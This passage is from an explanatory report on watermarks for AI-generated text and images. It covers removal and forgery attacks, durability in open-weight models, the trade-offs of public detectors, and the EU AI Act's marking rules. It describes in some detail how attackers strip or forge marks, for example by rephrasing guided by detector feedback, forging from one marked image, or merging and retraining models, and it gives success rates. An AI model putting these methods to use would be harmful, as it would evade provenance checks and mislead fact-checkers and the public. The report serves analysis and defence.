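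|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max, one key | 70% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Gumbel-max, two keys | 82% | 6.7% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Green list, one key | 90% | 8.6% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Green list, two keys | 95% | 34% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Rephrasing the whole text usually removed the mark while keeping the meaning close to the original, according to an automatic comparison. Changing a tenth of the text rarely removed it. The attacker therefore mainly loses the exact wording, which matters to a novelist but hardly at all to a spammer. The designs with a second key lose more marks because that key adds noise to the score, as it does in TextSeal. More marks would remain detectable at a looser false positive rate than at this strict one.

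How easily an attacker can erase an image watermark depends on what the attacker knows. Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) tested their own watermark in *The Stable Signature*. An attacker without special knowledge had to damage the picture noticeably to erase the mark, but one who had a component of the image generator could erase it and keep the quality high. Gowal and colleagues likewise write that which threats matter for SynthID depends on what is public or what an outsider can work out.

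Software can also add a mark to a picture after generation, but according to *Reject and Report* (2026), a change small enough to be invisible is easy to remove by redrawing the picture with another generative model.

### Why forgery can do more harm

Suppose a photographer takes a genuine picture of a police officer beating a protester. A supporter of the police copies an image generator's watermark onto the picture and posts it. A fact-checker who runs the posted copy through a detector finds the watermark, and the police can dismiss the picture as AI-made. *Reject and Report* says this kind of forgery increases the "liar's dividend", the advantage that dishonest people gain once the public knows that convincing fakes exist. Its experiments include forging a watermark on a real photograph from an American military archive.

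Removing watermarks leaves a fact-checker roughly where she would be without them, since a missing mark proves little anyway. Forgery weakens positive results, which are the only strong evidence a detector provides. In Google's hardest image test, a flag multiplied the odds that a picture was AI-made by about 1,000 (a 99.7 percent detection rate divided by a 0.1 percent false-positive rate). Removing half of all marks would cut that factor to about 500, which is still strong evidence, but forging marks on just 1 percent of the genuine pictures that people check would cut it to about 90.

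Google's detector at first labelled the five politicians' photographs as AI-made or AI-edited. Nobody suggested forgery, but a forged mark would have produced the same first result.

Forgery can also harm developers, because a forger can make their model appear to have produced violent or defamatory material. *Reject and Report* argues that a model's owner therefore needs to know about forgery attempts as well as reject them, and proposes a "forgery-evident" watermark for this purpose.

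Forgery is possible because most watermarks don't depend on what the content shows or says, so the same pattern can be added to any picture. A hash, by contrast, ties a content credential to one picture. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), a survey, distinguishes two kinds of image forgery. In one, the forger copies the mark from a marked picture to an existing clean one, and in the other, the forger generates a new picture that inherits the mark. In *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models* (2025), Elsahar, Lacatusu and colleagues needed only one marked image and no knowledge of the watermark's design. Their method worked against several watermarks that software adds after generation. SynthID's image mark is also added after generation.

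Credentials offer a partial defence. If the photographer's camera signed the original, she can produce a file with an intact record and no watermark. That helps her in a dispute, but not the people who see only the forged copy.

Text is harder to forge from scratch. Without a detector, Milis and colleagues succeeded in at most 0.4 percent of their attempts. Jovanović, Staab and Vechev showed in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024) that someone who collects many marked samples can do better. A forger can also start from text that already carries the mark and change a few words to reverse its meaning, such as by changing "acquitted" to "convicted" in a report about a trial. A detector that finds the mark cannot show whether the model wrote the harmful sentence. The more editing a mark survives, the better this kind of forgery works. One Gumbel-max mark remained detectable in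 more than 98 percent of texts after an attacker changed a tenth of each, so it would almost always survive one changed verb.

### Marks inside image models that anyone can run

When the marking step is separate from an open-weight model, it can be very easy for users to skip. Fernandez and colleagues point out that in the code published with Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022, the step was a single line that users could disable. Researchers have therefore tried to train the mark into the model's parameters, so that the model produces marked output even when run with ordinary software.

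Stable Signature, designed by Fernandez and colleagues, builds a watermark into image generators that first make a compressed version of a picture and then use a decoder to turn it into pixels. Researchers first train one network to write hidden messages into pictures and another, called the extractor, to read them, then keep only the extractor. Next, they choose a 48-bit signature and retrain the decoder until the extractor can read that signature in every picture the decoder makes. A penalty during retraining keeps the pictures close to those from the original decoder. The retraining takes about a minute on one graphics processor and uses fewer than 500 images.

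The detector counts how many of the 48 bits match the signature. In an unmarked picture, each bit should match by chance half the time, and the probability that at least 41 match is about 3 in 10 million. In practice, the bits often don't behave like fair coin tosses, so Fernandez and colleagues adjusted the extractor until its bits were balanced and unrelated to each other.

At a false positive rate of one in a billion, the method detected the watermark in 99 percent of unaltered pictures, 84 percent after cropping to a tenth of the original area, and 65 percent after a combination of cropping, brightening and compression. The developer can also give each customer a copy of the model with a different signature. Among 100,000 customers, the method traced an unaltered picture to the right one 98 percent of the time, and 40 percent after the combined edits. Two customers can defeat the tracing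 by averaging their models, because the bits where their signatures differ then become random.

Fernandez and colleagues also tried to remove the mark by further training, but visible flaws appeared in the pictures before it was gone. A year later, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Signature is Unstable*, removed the mark with a different form of further training while keeping the pictures' visual quality, so the earlier result showed only that one method of removal had failed.

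Rebuffi, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models*, moved the mark from the pixels to the compressed version of the picture. When they trained a decoder simply to reproduce pictures with a mark made of fine pixel detail, it learned the mark so poorly that the extractor read 51 percent of the bits correctly, about what guessing would give. With a mark designed for the compressed version, the extractor read 94 percent correctly, averaged over many kinds of edit. Extra training raised this to 97 percent.

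They could place this mark either in the decoder or in the part of the model that builds the picture. A mark in the decoder is unaffected by further training of the rest of the model, but a user can replace the decoder with an unmarked one. A mark in the rest of the model survives a new decoder but can fade when users train the model further. Rebuffi and colleagues recommend marking the rest of the model if an unmarked version of the decoder is already public.

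### Marks inside language models

For text, the main method is watermark distillation, introduced in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2023). A "student" model learns to copy a "teacher" model that runs with an ordinary watermark. If the teacher's green list raises the chance of "cool" from 40 to 83 percent, the student learns to give "cool" an 83 percent chance by itself, so it writes marked text even when the user's software samples tokens in the ordinary way. Gu and colleagues found that students can learn the pattern well but need much more training data when the watermark distorts the text less. They also found that further training on normal text makes the student's mark fade.

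Users routinely train open models further to adapt them to a subject or a language. They also store the parameters less precisely to save memory (quantisation), delete some of them (pruning) or blend several models into one (merging). Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, use "durability" for a mark's ability to survive such changes and "robustness" for its ability to survive edits to the text. They tested five watermarks in a model with 7 billion parameters. The table gives their results for the distilled green list at a false positive rate of 5 percent. Light training adjusts only a small set of added parameters, and full training adjusts all the model's parameters.

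| Change to the model | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| Quantisation | 98–99% |
| Pruning up to half of the parameters | 98–100% |
| Merging in equal parts with the unmarked original | 50% |
| Light training on web text, short | 76% |
| Light training on web text, five times longer | 52% |
| Full training on web text, short | 35% |
| Full training on web text, five times longer | 22% |

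Each figure comes from 100 texts, so differences of a few points mean little, but the drop after training is far larger. None of the five watermarks stayed above 50 percent after the short round of full training on web text. Training on mathematics did less damage to the mark in general prose, but weakened it sharply in mathematical answers. A mark seems to fade fastest in the subject of the new training.

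Training a model on more marked text helps its watermark survive further training. Gloaguen and colleagues increased a small model's marked training data from about 40 million tokens to 9 billion. After the longer round of further training on web text, the detection rate was 63 percent instead of 47, at a stricter false positive rate of 1 percent. They doubt that the gain justifies the extra training for large models.

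### Newer designs for language models

Later researchers simulate the damage during training, much as designers of image watermarks simulate cropping and compression. *OpenMarkX* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trains the model and the detector's rule together and penalises the model when a simulated change to its parameters would erase the mark. After a short round of further training, the detector identified 70 percent of texts, compared with 48 percent for the best earlier method tested. After a round five times longer, the rates were 37 and 23 percent. The improvement is clear, but a detector that misses most texts is of limited use.

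*Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to merging, which matters because users have shared more than 40,000 merged models on Hugging Face, a website for open models. At each training step, the method blends the marked model with the unmarked original and trains the blend to keep the mark. With one common merging method, this raised detection by 25 percentage points on average and by 51 at most. Further training before the merge still cut the detection rate from about 98 percent to between 15 and 25 percent on the subject of that training, and to between 28 and 40 percent on other subjects.

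Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, do not retrain the language model. They edit its last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each token. The edit sorts contexts by meaning and raises the scores of a different green list for each group, so a paraphrase tends to call up the same list as the original. The detector compares two versions of the model:

score = average over tokens of ln(probability in the marked model / probability in the original)

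In the weather example, "cool" contributes ln(0.83/0.40) = 0.73 and "warm" contributes ln(0.17/0.60) = −1.26. At choices like this one, marked text averages about +0.39 and text from the original model about −0.47.

At a false positive rate of 1 percent, the detection rate was close to 100 percent on unaltered text from the two models tested. After paraphrasing, it fell to 91 percent for one model and 79 percent for the other. An attacker who replaced the last layer and retrained it on 800 million tokens got a model that wrote far worse than the marked one. After one of the models was trained to follow instructions, the mark was still detectable in all of its news-style text but in only 70 percent of its answers to instructions.

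The design requires the detector to run a language model on every text it checks. Its scores on unmarked text vary with the source, so nobody can calculate one false positive rate for all writing. The developer must also keep the original last layer secret, because anyone with both the original and marked layers could subtract one from the other and find the mark. The method therefore cannot protect models whose unmarked weights are already public.

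Independent results for the same kind of watermark are less encouraging. Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard (2026), in *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification*, found that 86 to 95 percent of texts remained detectable after quantisation or pruning. After brief, light further training, only 29 percent remained detectable in one model and 12 percent in the other. *MarkTune* (2025) reports better resistance to changes to the model, and detection close to that of watermarks applied during generation. The method rewards the model during training for text that is both detectable and well written.

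Even a durable mark would prove less on an open model than on a closed one. Gloaguen and colleagues point out that anyone with the weights hardly needs to forge the mark, because they can make the model itself write harmful text that carries it. A detector could then show that some copy of the model wrote a text, but not that the developer's safeguards had failed. People who want unmarked text can also download a comparable model whose developer never added a mark, which is simpler than training one away.

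## Whether detectors should be public

A public detector would let anyone who removes or forges a watermark check whether it worked. Developers have therefore mostly kept their text detectors private, which also prevents editors, teachers and people accused of using AI from checking a text themselves. Scott Aaronson, who devised the Gumbel-max rule, said he was "disappointed" at the lack of effective detection tools for the public, as Byrne reported in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle* (2026).

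### Four kinds of openness

A developer can open a watermark in four ways:

1. It can publish the marking code, so that others can add the same kind of mark to their own models' output.
2. It can publish the key. Anyone can then run the detector on their own computer, but anyone can also write text that the detector will flag.
3. It can keep the key and run a public checking service, where people upload a text or file and get an answer.
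4. It can use a scheme in which a secret key makes the mark and a public key only verifies it. Anyone can then check for the mark, but only the developer can create it.

Google released the code for SynthID-Text, its text watermark, in 2024. Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* explains that developers can turn the watermark on while generating text with any language model, and gives an example of training a detector. The code does not let anyone check text for Gemini's watermark, because Google keeps the keys for it secret. Google has not released the networks that watermark its images, audio and video, but anyone can check a file for those watermarks on its website.

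Open code helps attackers somewhat even without the key, because they can practise on a copy with their own keys. Milis and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained rewording models this way. The models removed every watermark tested, with almost no loss of quality and without using a detector. They also worked on watermarks they had not been trained on.

Content credentials already let anyone verify a record without being able to forge it. Anthropic's file checker can therefore run entirely in the user's browser, and the file never leaves their device. Watermarks that anyone can check but not forge are much harder to build.

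### The argument for secrecy

The usual case for keeping a detector private has three steps:

1. A public detector gives attackers feedback on their attempts.
2. The feedback makes removal or forgery much easier.
3. The extra harm outweighs the benefit of letting everyone check.

Every public detector gives some feedback, but the amount varies. One service might answer only "mark found" or "no mark found", while another might show how strongly each word matches the key. In October 2026, Milis and colleagues at Meta and the University of Maryland tested how much each kind of answer helps an attacker. They say that watermarking researchers had long assumed feedback helps attackers but had not measured the effect.

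For the removal tests, an open-weight model wrote marked answers to 1,000 questions from ELI5, the Reddit dataset that OpenAI also used. For the forgery tests, the attackers tried to add the mark to 1,000 answers written by people, which averaged 220 tokens. The attackers had one of four levels of access:

- no detector
- a yes-or-no answer
- a p-value, the probability that unmarked text would score at least as high
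- a separate score for every token

Milis and colleagues found that a p-value is about as useful to an attacker as the token scores. An attacker can estimate how much a word contributes by submitting a text with and without it and comparing the p-values.

An attacker who gets only yes-or-no answers can have a small language model reword the text, gently at first and then more freely, and keep the first version that the detector does not flag. An attacker who gets token scores can use them to guide the choice of every word. In the earlier weather example, the key gave "warm" r = 0.3 and "cool" r = 0.7, so the watermarked model wrote "cool", which adds 1.20 to the detector's score. An attacker can apply the same rule with each r replaced by 1 − r. "Warm" then scores 0.7^(1/0.6) ≈ 0.55 and "cool" scores 0.3^(1/0.4) ≈ 0.05, so the attacker's model writes "warm", which adds only 0.36. A forger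 instead favours words with a high r.

The table shows how often each attack succeeded against text marked by Gumbel-max with one key.

| Access to the detector | Removal by rephrasing | Removal by changing a tenth of the text | Forgery by rephrasing | Forgery by changing a tenth of the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Yes or no | 81% | 1.6% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Token scores | 99.9% | 72% | 21% | 56% |

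An attacker who can see token scores can remove most marks with light edits, which almost never works without a detector. The scores also make forgery practical, when it would otherwise depend on luck. With the green list, rephrasing guided by token scores forged the mark in 79 percent of texts. These results are a strong reason not to publish a watermark's key, because anyone with the key can calculate the token scores.

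Yes-or-no answers from a detector help an attacker much less. With them, rephrasing removed the watermark 11 percentage points more often, and the attacker could change the text slightly less. With the green list the gain was smaller, from 90 to 96 percent.

A public detector also lets attackers know whether they have removed the watermark, a benefit the success rates don't measure. A student who has an essay reworded without access to a detector has about a 30 percent chance of handing in a marked essay, and not knowing whether it is marked may deter some students. With a public detector, the 19 percent whose essays still carry the mark would find out before handing them in, and could rewrite them or start again.

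Forgery using a detector's yes-or-no answers also becomes easier with more attempts. At a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, a forger who submits 1,000 independent rewordings of a text has about a 63 percent chance of getting at least one flagged by luck. At the 1 percent rate of OpenAI's text detector, 100 rewordings give about the same chance. The attackers in the tests tried only a few versions of each text. A company can limit how many checks each user makes, and Milis and colleagues also suggest answering at random when a score is close to the threshold.

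The tests used the researchers' own versions of the watermarks, not any company's live detector, and textGrain came out too late to be included. The model that reworded the texts had only 3 billion parameters. A better one would probably remove more marks without a detector, so access to one would add less. Several of the researchers also helped design TextSeal, the Meta watermark that their proposed remedy builds on. Even so, the results are the best evidence available on the harm a public text detector could do, and they support keeping keys and detailed scores secret much more than they support withholding a yes-or-no service with limits on use.

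### Publishing half of the key

Milis and colleagues propose a remedy that resembles a 1997 method for marking video. The developer marks text with two keys, and the software picks one at random for each token, as in TextSeal. A public detector uses one key. The developer keeps the other secret and runs a private detector that uses both.

The private detector adds a text's scores under the two keys to check whether the text is marked, and subtracts one score from the other to check whether someone has tampered with it. The two scores should be about equal in any text that nobody has attacked, marked or not. An attacker guided by the public detector changes only the public score, which increases the difference.

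Suppose a forger edits a 220-token text written by a person. The public and private scores both start at about 220, and the edits raise only the public one. Each added point raises both their sum and their difference by one point, and in unmarked text both vary by chance by about √440 ≈ 21 points. The forger therefore reaches the thresholds for "marked" and "tampered" at about the same time. The forgery succeeds only if the private score happens to be a little above average, as it does in about half of all texts. In the tests, the most successful forger, who had detailed feedback and aimed for this narrow gap, succeeded with 45 percent of texts. Forgers who pushed the public score as high as possible did worse.

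An attacker who got only yes-or-no answers from the public detector was no better at evading the private detector than one who rephrased the text without any detector. This is because the attacker stopped as soon as the public detector's answer changed, when the private detector could usually still find the mark. An attacker who saw detailed scores and accounted for the private key removed 99 percent of marks by rephrasing, compared with 81 percent without a detector. That cuts the share of marks that survive from 19 percent to 1 percent, though Milis and colleagues describe the gain as slight.

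The scheme also makes the public detector weaker, because half of the tokens carry no evidence for its key. The hundred even choices that scored 5 standard deviations with one key and 3.5 with two would score only 2.5 with the public key alone. To reach the same score, the public detector therefore needs about twice as much text as the private one, and four times as much as a detector for text watermarked with a single key.

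The detector can also wrongly report either a mark or tampering in unmarked text, which doubles the error rate to 0.2 percent. An attacker who works out the pattern from a large collection of marked text can raise both scores, so the tampering test does not detect the forgery. Such attacks forged the mark on most texts when the window was two tokens long, but on at most 3 percent when it was three.

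The most serious drawback is that only the developer can run the tampering test. If a forger fools the public detector, a newspaper that relies on it will see "mark found" and will not learn that the mark is forged unless the developer tells it.

### Marks that anyone can verify

A public-key watermark would solve this problem if anyone could verify it but only the developer could create it. The obvious method is to hide a digital signature in the text. A common type of signature is 512 bits long, and a choice as open as the one between "warm" and "cool" can carry at most 0.97 bits. The text would need at least 528 such choices to hold one signature, and more to allow error correction. Milis and colleagues add that such schemes work only if an unbroken stretch of the text survives, and a signature with even one wrong bit fails verification.

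*DHMARK* (Fu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes DHMark, a scheme in which the developer signs a short record, 32 bits by default, and puts it in a public registry instead of hiding the signature in the text. Software expands those bits into many yes-or-no equations, such as whether the third, eighth and twentieth bits add up to an odd number. A public rule assigns each candidate token an equation and an answer to it. If "cool" has the right answer to its equation and "warm" has the wrong one, the software makes "cool" more likely.

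To check a text, a person applies the public rule to its tokens, takes the majority answer to each equation, and compares the results with the signed records in the registry. Because many tokens contribute an answer to each equation, the check can succeed even after edits make some of those answers wrong.

The first tests are promising but small. Fu and colleagues used 30 prompts for each setting. The detector found the watermark in every unedited marked text, and in at least 97 percent of marked texts after each of eight kinds of change, including truncation, substituted words and copying into another document. It found no watermark in the unmarked control texts. With only 30 controls, however, the actual false positive rate could be as high as about 10 percent.

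Making the scheme open has other drawbacks. It changes the model's word probabilities, so it is not distortion-free. It also adds a cryptographic calculation for candidate tokens, and somebody has to maintain the registry. More importantly, Fu and colleagues acknowledge that if everyone can calculate the answers attached to each token, an attacker can use them to write new text that matches an existing record. The signature prevents outsiders from creating new records, but it may not prevent them from writing text that appears to come from the developer. DHMark is therefore closer to a published key than to the fourth kind of openness. Fu and colleagues also warn that a marked passage pasted into another document still passes the test, so a positive result does not show where the surrounding text came from.

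Other researchers have tried using one neural network to write the mark and a separate one to detect it. An outsider cannot easily work out the first network from the second, but this protection depends on the networks and has no cryptographic guarantee. Milis and colleagues conclude that no cryptographic method is yet robust, fast and publicly verifiable at the same time.

### What the companies have opened

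The table shows which parts of their marks three companies had opened by early December 2026. All of them keep their watermark keys secret.

| Mark | Marking code | Who can use the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Google, text | Open since 2024 | No public access for Gemini text |
| Google, images, audio and video | Closed | Anyone, since 7 October |
| OpenAI, text | Open-source release promised | Approved researchers and expert organisations |
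| OpenAI, images and audio | Google's SynthID, closed | Anyone |
| Anthropic, text | Based on SynthID-Text, which is open | Eligible organisations |

When Google opened its detector to everyone, it said the tool would work with Apple's models "soon" (Romero, 2026). According to Google, the version it tested with a limited group in 2025 accepted text, but the public version does not, and it no longer shows where in a file the mark is. Whatever Google's reasons, both changes give attackers less feedback.

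Developers can build OpenAI's public checker for images and audio into their own software, but they must apply to use it beyond a set limit. OpenAI also restricted access to an earlier tool, an image classifier that it opened to selected testers in 2024, two years before it launched the public checker.

OpenAI decides case by case who can access the textGrain detector, according to Southern. Business Today's *OpenAI plans to watermark ChatGPT and Codex text output in EU* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the detector's weaknesses contributed to the decision, and that approved researchers can help evaluate its reliability and responsible uses, reasons unrelated to attackers.

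The risk of false accusations is a better reason to restrict a detector than the fear that attackers will use its results to defeat the watermark. If people used the text detector as often as Google's media checks, about a million times a day, and all of the texts were unmarked, a false positive rate of 1 percent would produce 10,000 wrong flags a day, some of which would lead to accusations. Restricting access limits who can act on these mistakes, but it doesn't make the detector more accurate, and anyone can already use a commercial classifier to accuse someone.

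Engadget reported that OpenAI plans to publish the textGrain code. This would let other developers add the watermark to their own models and let researchers test the real design, but it would not let the public check text from ChatGPT either.

Anthropic's private preview of text detection is also open to educational organisations, the media, civil society groups in the EU and some companies that must check their own Claude output. Anthropic plans to widen access over time, but gives no date.

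Access to text watermark detectors has changed little since October. Anthropic extended its watermark to four older models on 16 November, but New University's *New AI watermarks blur the line on who wrote what* (2026) found eight days later that both companies still restricted their detectors. In early December, Anthropic's help page still described text detection as a private preview.

### Who checks the detector

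Educational organisations can apply to Anthropic for access to its detector, so a university may be able to test a student's essay with a tool that the student cannot use. Simon Cole, a criminologist at the University of California, Irvine, who studies forensic science, told *New University* that this could be a problem if an accused person cannot repeat the test or examine the detector. He thinks courts could still hear such evidence if lawyers presented it carefully, but should demand independent proof that the detector is accurate. A defendant might also ask to see the algorithm, and the company might refuse, citing trade secrets.

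An outside auditor can measure a detector's accuracy without seeing the key or the algorithm. The auditor could mix 10,000 passages written by people before chatbots existed with a set of watermarked passages, submit them all without saying which is which, and count the errors. If the false positive rate is 1 percent, the detector should flag about 100 of the human passages, give or take 10 or 20. The auditor would need permission to make that many checks. OpenAI offers it for images and audio, but only selected researchers can get it for text.

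Public access has already helped outsiders find faults, such as Google's apparent errors on the five politicians' photographs. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* tested the tools of thirteen companies in August 2026 and concluded that they "need work". Only a small group can look for similar faults in the text detectors.

A successful audit covers only the version of the detector that the auditor tested, and the company could change it the next day. Fu and colleagues describe a proposed remedy called PVMark. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing the secret behind it, to show that the company's private detector processed a given text in the agreed way. This would help an accused student who suspects that the company reported the wrong result. It would not show that the agreed method makes few mistakes,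 so the student would still need the results of an audit.

Auditors also have no agreed standard to apply. Desmarais found no clear legal benchmark for how well a watermark must work. Researchers at Northern University in Bangladesh examined three watermarks and argued that none was certain enough to count as forensic evidence in an American court, according to Hindustan Times' *Watermarking AI-generated text is getting easier*.

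Independent checks also matter because developers have an interest in the result. If someone uses a company's model to write a defamatory article, the company benefits when its own detector finds no watermark. If the article is a forgery that carries the company's watermark, the company benefits from reporting tampering, and with a split key only the company could do so.

### Checking several developers' marks at once

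A person who finds a suspicious picture or paragraph rarely knows which company's model might have made it. OpenAI's checker looks only for OpenAI's signals, so it gives no result for a picture from Gemini, even though that picture carries the same kind of watermark. Google's detector covers pictures from both companies.

Google named five SynthID partners in July 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *What A Claude Watermark Can & Can't Tell You About Authorship*. Sharing Google's watermark saves smaller companies from designing their own, but it gives Google great influence over what counts as AI-made. Google sets the detection threshold, decides when to update the detector and can correct a result, as it did with the politicians' photographs. A method that removes SynthID would also probably work on every partner's content. OpenAI reduces its dependence on Google by running its own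 checker and adding content credentials to its images.

Companies have no shared watermark for text. A single website could send a passage to every company's detector, but with five detectors that each have a false positive rate of 1 percent, an unmarked passage would have a 4.9 percent chance of being wrongly flagged at least once. To bring that chance back to 1 percent, each detector would need a false positive rate of 0.2 percent. On the bell curve used earlier, textGrain's detection rate on 200-token passages would then fall from 80 percent to about 61 percent. The website would also have to send each passage to five companies, which a journalist with a confidential document could not accept.

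With split keys, each company could publish its public half, and anyone could test a passage against all of them on their own computer. Milis and colleagues see this as a way for platforms to add other companies' marks to their own checks. Their example is a person who wants to know whether someone's AI agent wrote an email they received. Most such emails would arrive unaltered, so the ease of removing a mark would matter little. But publishing the keys would give attackers the token scores, and detection with the public halves would need much longer passages than the companies' private detectors do. Each company could instead run its own yes-or-no service, which is safer against forgery but brings back the problem of confidential documents.

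One program can already check credentials in files from many companies, because each company signs its records in the same format and publishes its public key. Google has added this check to Gemini, and *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* (Tarre, 2026) describes wider support for credentials in Google's other products. OpenAI says it wants to support checks that work across companies, but it has not announced one for text.

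## What the law requires developers to mark

In the European Union, developers no longer decide alone whether to mark AI output and offer a detector, because Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, regulates both. Paragraph 2, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, requires providers of AI systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to ensure that the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Their technical solutions must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically ...". To judge what is feasible, providers may consider the limits of each type of content, the cost and the generally acknowledged state of the art.

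### Who must mark, and what counts as a mark

A provider is a company, public body or person that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name, whether free or paid. A travel agency that builds a chatbot on another company's model and sells it under its own brand is the chatbot's provider. GeekWeek's *Unia rozszerza zakazy dla AI. Gigantyczne kary za łamanie przepisów* notes that using someone else's model does not remove a provider's responsibility. The agency may rely on the model developer's watermark but must answer for the result. Providers outside the EU are covered if they offer the system there or if people use its output there, though incidental or unforeseeable use does not count by itself.

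The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain the Article's main terms. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. A mark is machine-readable if software can easily find and extract it without human help, so a visible logo is not enough. "Detectable" means that people who may see or hear the content can check it and get an answer they can read. A provider that marks its output but offers no way to detect the mark does not comply.

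The Commission defines the four tests as follows:

- **Effective:** the detector finds the provider's marks, and people can use it to tell the provider's AI output from other content.
- **Reliable:** it does this accurately under normal conditions, across all the kinds of content the system makes.
- **Robust:** it still does this after common alterations and deliberate attacks.
- **Interoperable:** marks and detectors work across different companies' systems, whichever technique each company uses.

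Whether a marking method is technically feasible does not depend on the provider's own resources, so a small company cannot argue that it lacks the skills to use a widely available one. Providers do not have to use techniques that are still experimental or not yet on the market, but they must update their marks as the technology improves.

### What needs no mark

Article 50 exempts AI systems from marking to the extent that they assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's material or its meaning. The Commission's examples include grammar correction, minor polishing, cropping, blurring faces, colouring a black-and-white photograph and transcribing a conversation. Developers must mark summaries, photographs whose meaning changes because AI has removed a person, realistic speech in a particular person's voice, and rewrites that change style, structure and meaning.

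The Commission's final Guidelines list AI translations of text among the alterations that do not need a mark, although Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the rules, lists translations among those that do. A student who has Claude translate her Polish essay into English gets a watermark that, on the Commission's reading, the law does not require.

The Commission also says the duty does not cover source code, including comments that form an integral part of it. It also excludes single words, image captions, messages that only machines read, and some technical documents that never leave a company. A car's navigation system can mark its output with metadata alone if that output cannot leave the vehicle.

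### The separate duty to label

Article 50(4) applies to deployers, the organisations and people who use an AI system professionally. They must tell the audience when content is a deepfake, meaning an AI-made or AI-altered image, recording or video that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. They must also disclose when AI has generated or altered text published to inform the public on matters of public interest.

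If a campaign group uses an image generator to make a realistic picture of a minister accepting a bribe, the company behind the generator must put a machine-readable mark in the picture. The group must add its own label that people can see without special tools. If the picture is part of an evidently satirical or artistic work, the group must still disclose the deepfake, but may do so in a way that does not spoil the work.

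Text needs no visible label if a person has reviewed its substance and someone takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. A spell-check does not count as review, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. An article that ChatGPT drafts and a newspaper editor approves can therefore appear without a label, although the provider still has to watermark the draft.

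Under the Act, private individuals who share deepfakes for personal reasons are not deployers and have no duty to label them. Online platforms that only distribute other people's content are not deployers either. The Commission encourages platforms to preserve the marks, but Article 50 does not require it.

### The dates and the December deadline

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave providers until 2 December to mark the output of systems that were already on the market by 2 August. The extension covered only marking and detection, so the labelling duties began in August. Nobody has to mark content generated before 2 August.

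The extra time ended as planned. Two new bans took effect the same day, on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent and on those that generate child sexual abuse material, according to *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), an article of 3 December by the Irish law firm William Fry. *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026), a Loyens & Loeff note dated 4 December, still advised companies to work out where they use generative AI and whether they are providers or deployers.

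Infostart's *Mostantól vízjelezni kell az AI által készített képeket, videókat, szövegeket* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the deadline, says that providers must mark all the text, images, audio and video their systems create, but it omits the exceptions above. The report also warns that students who hand in a chatbot's essay now run a much greater risk, but adds that rewriting the sentences a little, translating the text into English and back, or passing it through an open model would remove the mark. OpenAI's synonym tests show that this is an exaggeration for slight rewriting.

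A provider or deployer that breaks Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. National authorities do most of the enforcement, but the EU's AI Office is responsible when one company provides both the model and the system built on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Anyone affected can file a complaint.

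### The Code of Practice

Article 50 does not name a marking method. The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out one way to comply. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged the Code adequate. Under the Code, providers combine a hidden watermark with digitally signed metadata, such as content credentials, wherever the format can carry both.

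| Content | Hidden watermark | Signed metadata | Who must be able to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, audio and video | Yes | Yes | Anyone who may be exposed to it |
| Text in a file, such as a PDF | Yes | Yes | Anyone who may be exposed to it |
| Chat or web text over 200 tokens | Yes | Not possible | At least verified experts |
| Chat or web text under 200 tokens | No | Not possible | Nobody, since there is no mark |

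Providers may also keep logs or fingerprints of their output, but these are not enough by themselves. Signatories must not promote tools designed to remove marks, and they must try to preserve metadata already on a file when their system edits it.

The Code covers detectors in more detail than the Act does. Detectors must be free, although a provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very large numbers of checks. The result must show whether it rests on a watermark or on metadata, and the provider must delete the submitted content immediately after the check. Users can ask for a digitally signed copy of the result, with a hash of the content and the time. A student accused of using AI could use this copy to prove what the detector found if her university later misreported it. If a provider replaces a detector, the new one must be able to read the old marks.

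For ordinary text, providers may restrict the watermark detector to verified experts, because the results are less reliable and could mislead people. These experts include regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations and civil society groups. The restriction must end once better detectors become established, but the Code sets no date. The Commission's definition of "detectable" requires that people exposed to the content have the means to check it, which most readers lack if only experts can use the detector. Because the Commission accepted the Code with this exception, action against signatories on this point is unlikely, but a court could still read the Act differently.

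Signatories must also make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027. They can agree on a common way to query one another's detectors, build a shared detector, or add a "signpost" to their content. A signpost is an openly readable signal that shows which company's detector to use. With one, a journalist would not have to send a confidential paragraph to every AI company in turn.

### Open-weight models under the Code

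The duty to mark applies to AI systems, such as chatbots and image apps, not to models by themselves. The Act's general exemption for open-source systems does not extend to Article 50, so a company that offers a public chatbot built on an open-weight model must mark the chatbot's output. Developers that publish only a model's parameters may sign the Code voluntarily, and the Code encourages such developers to build in a watermark so that companies using the model can comply more easily.

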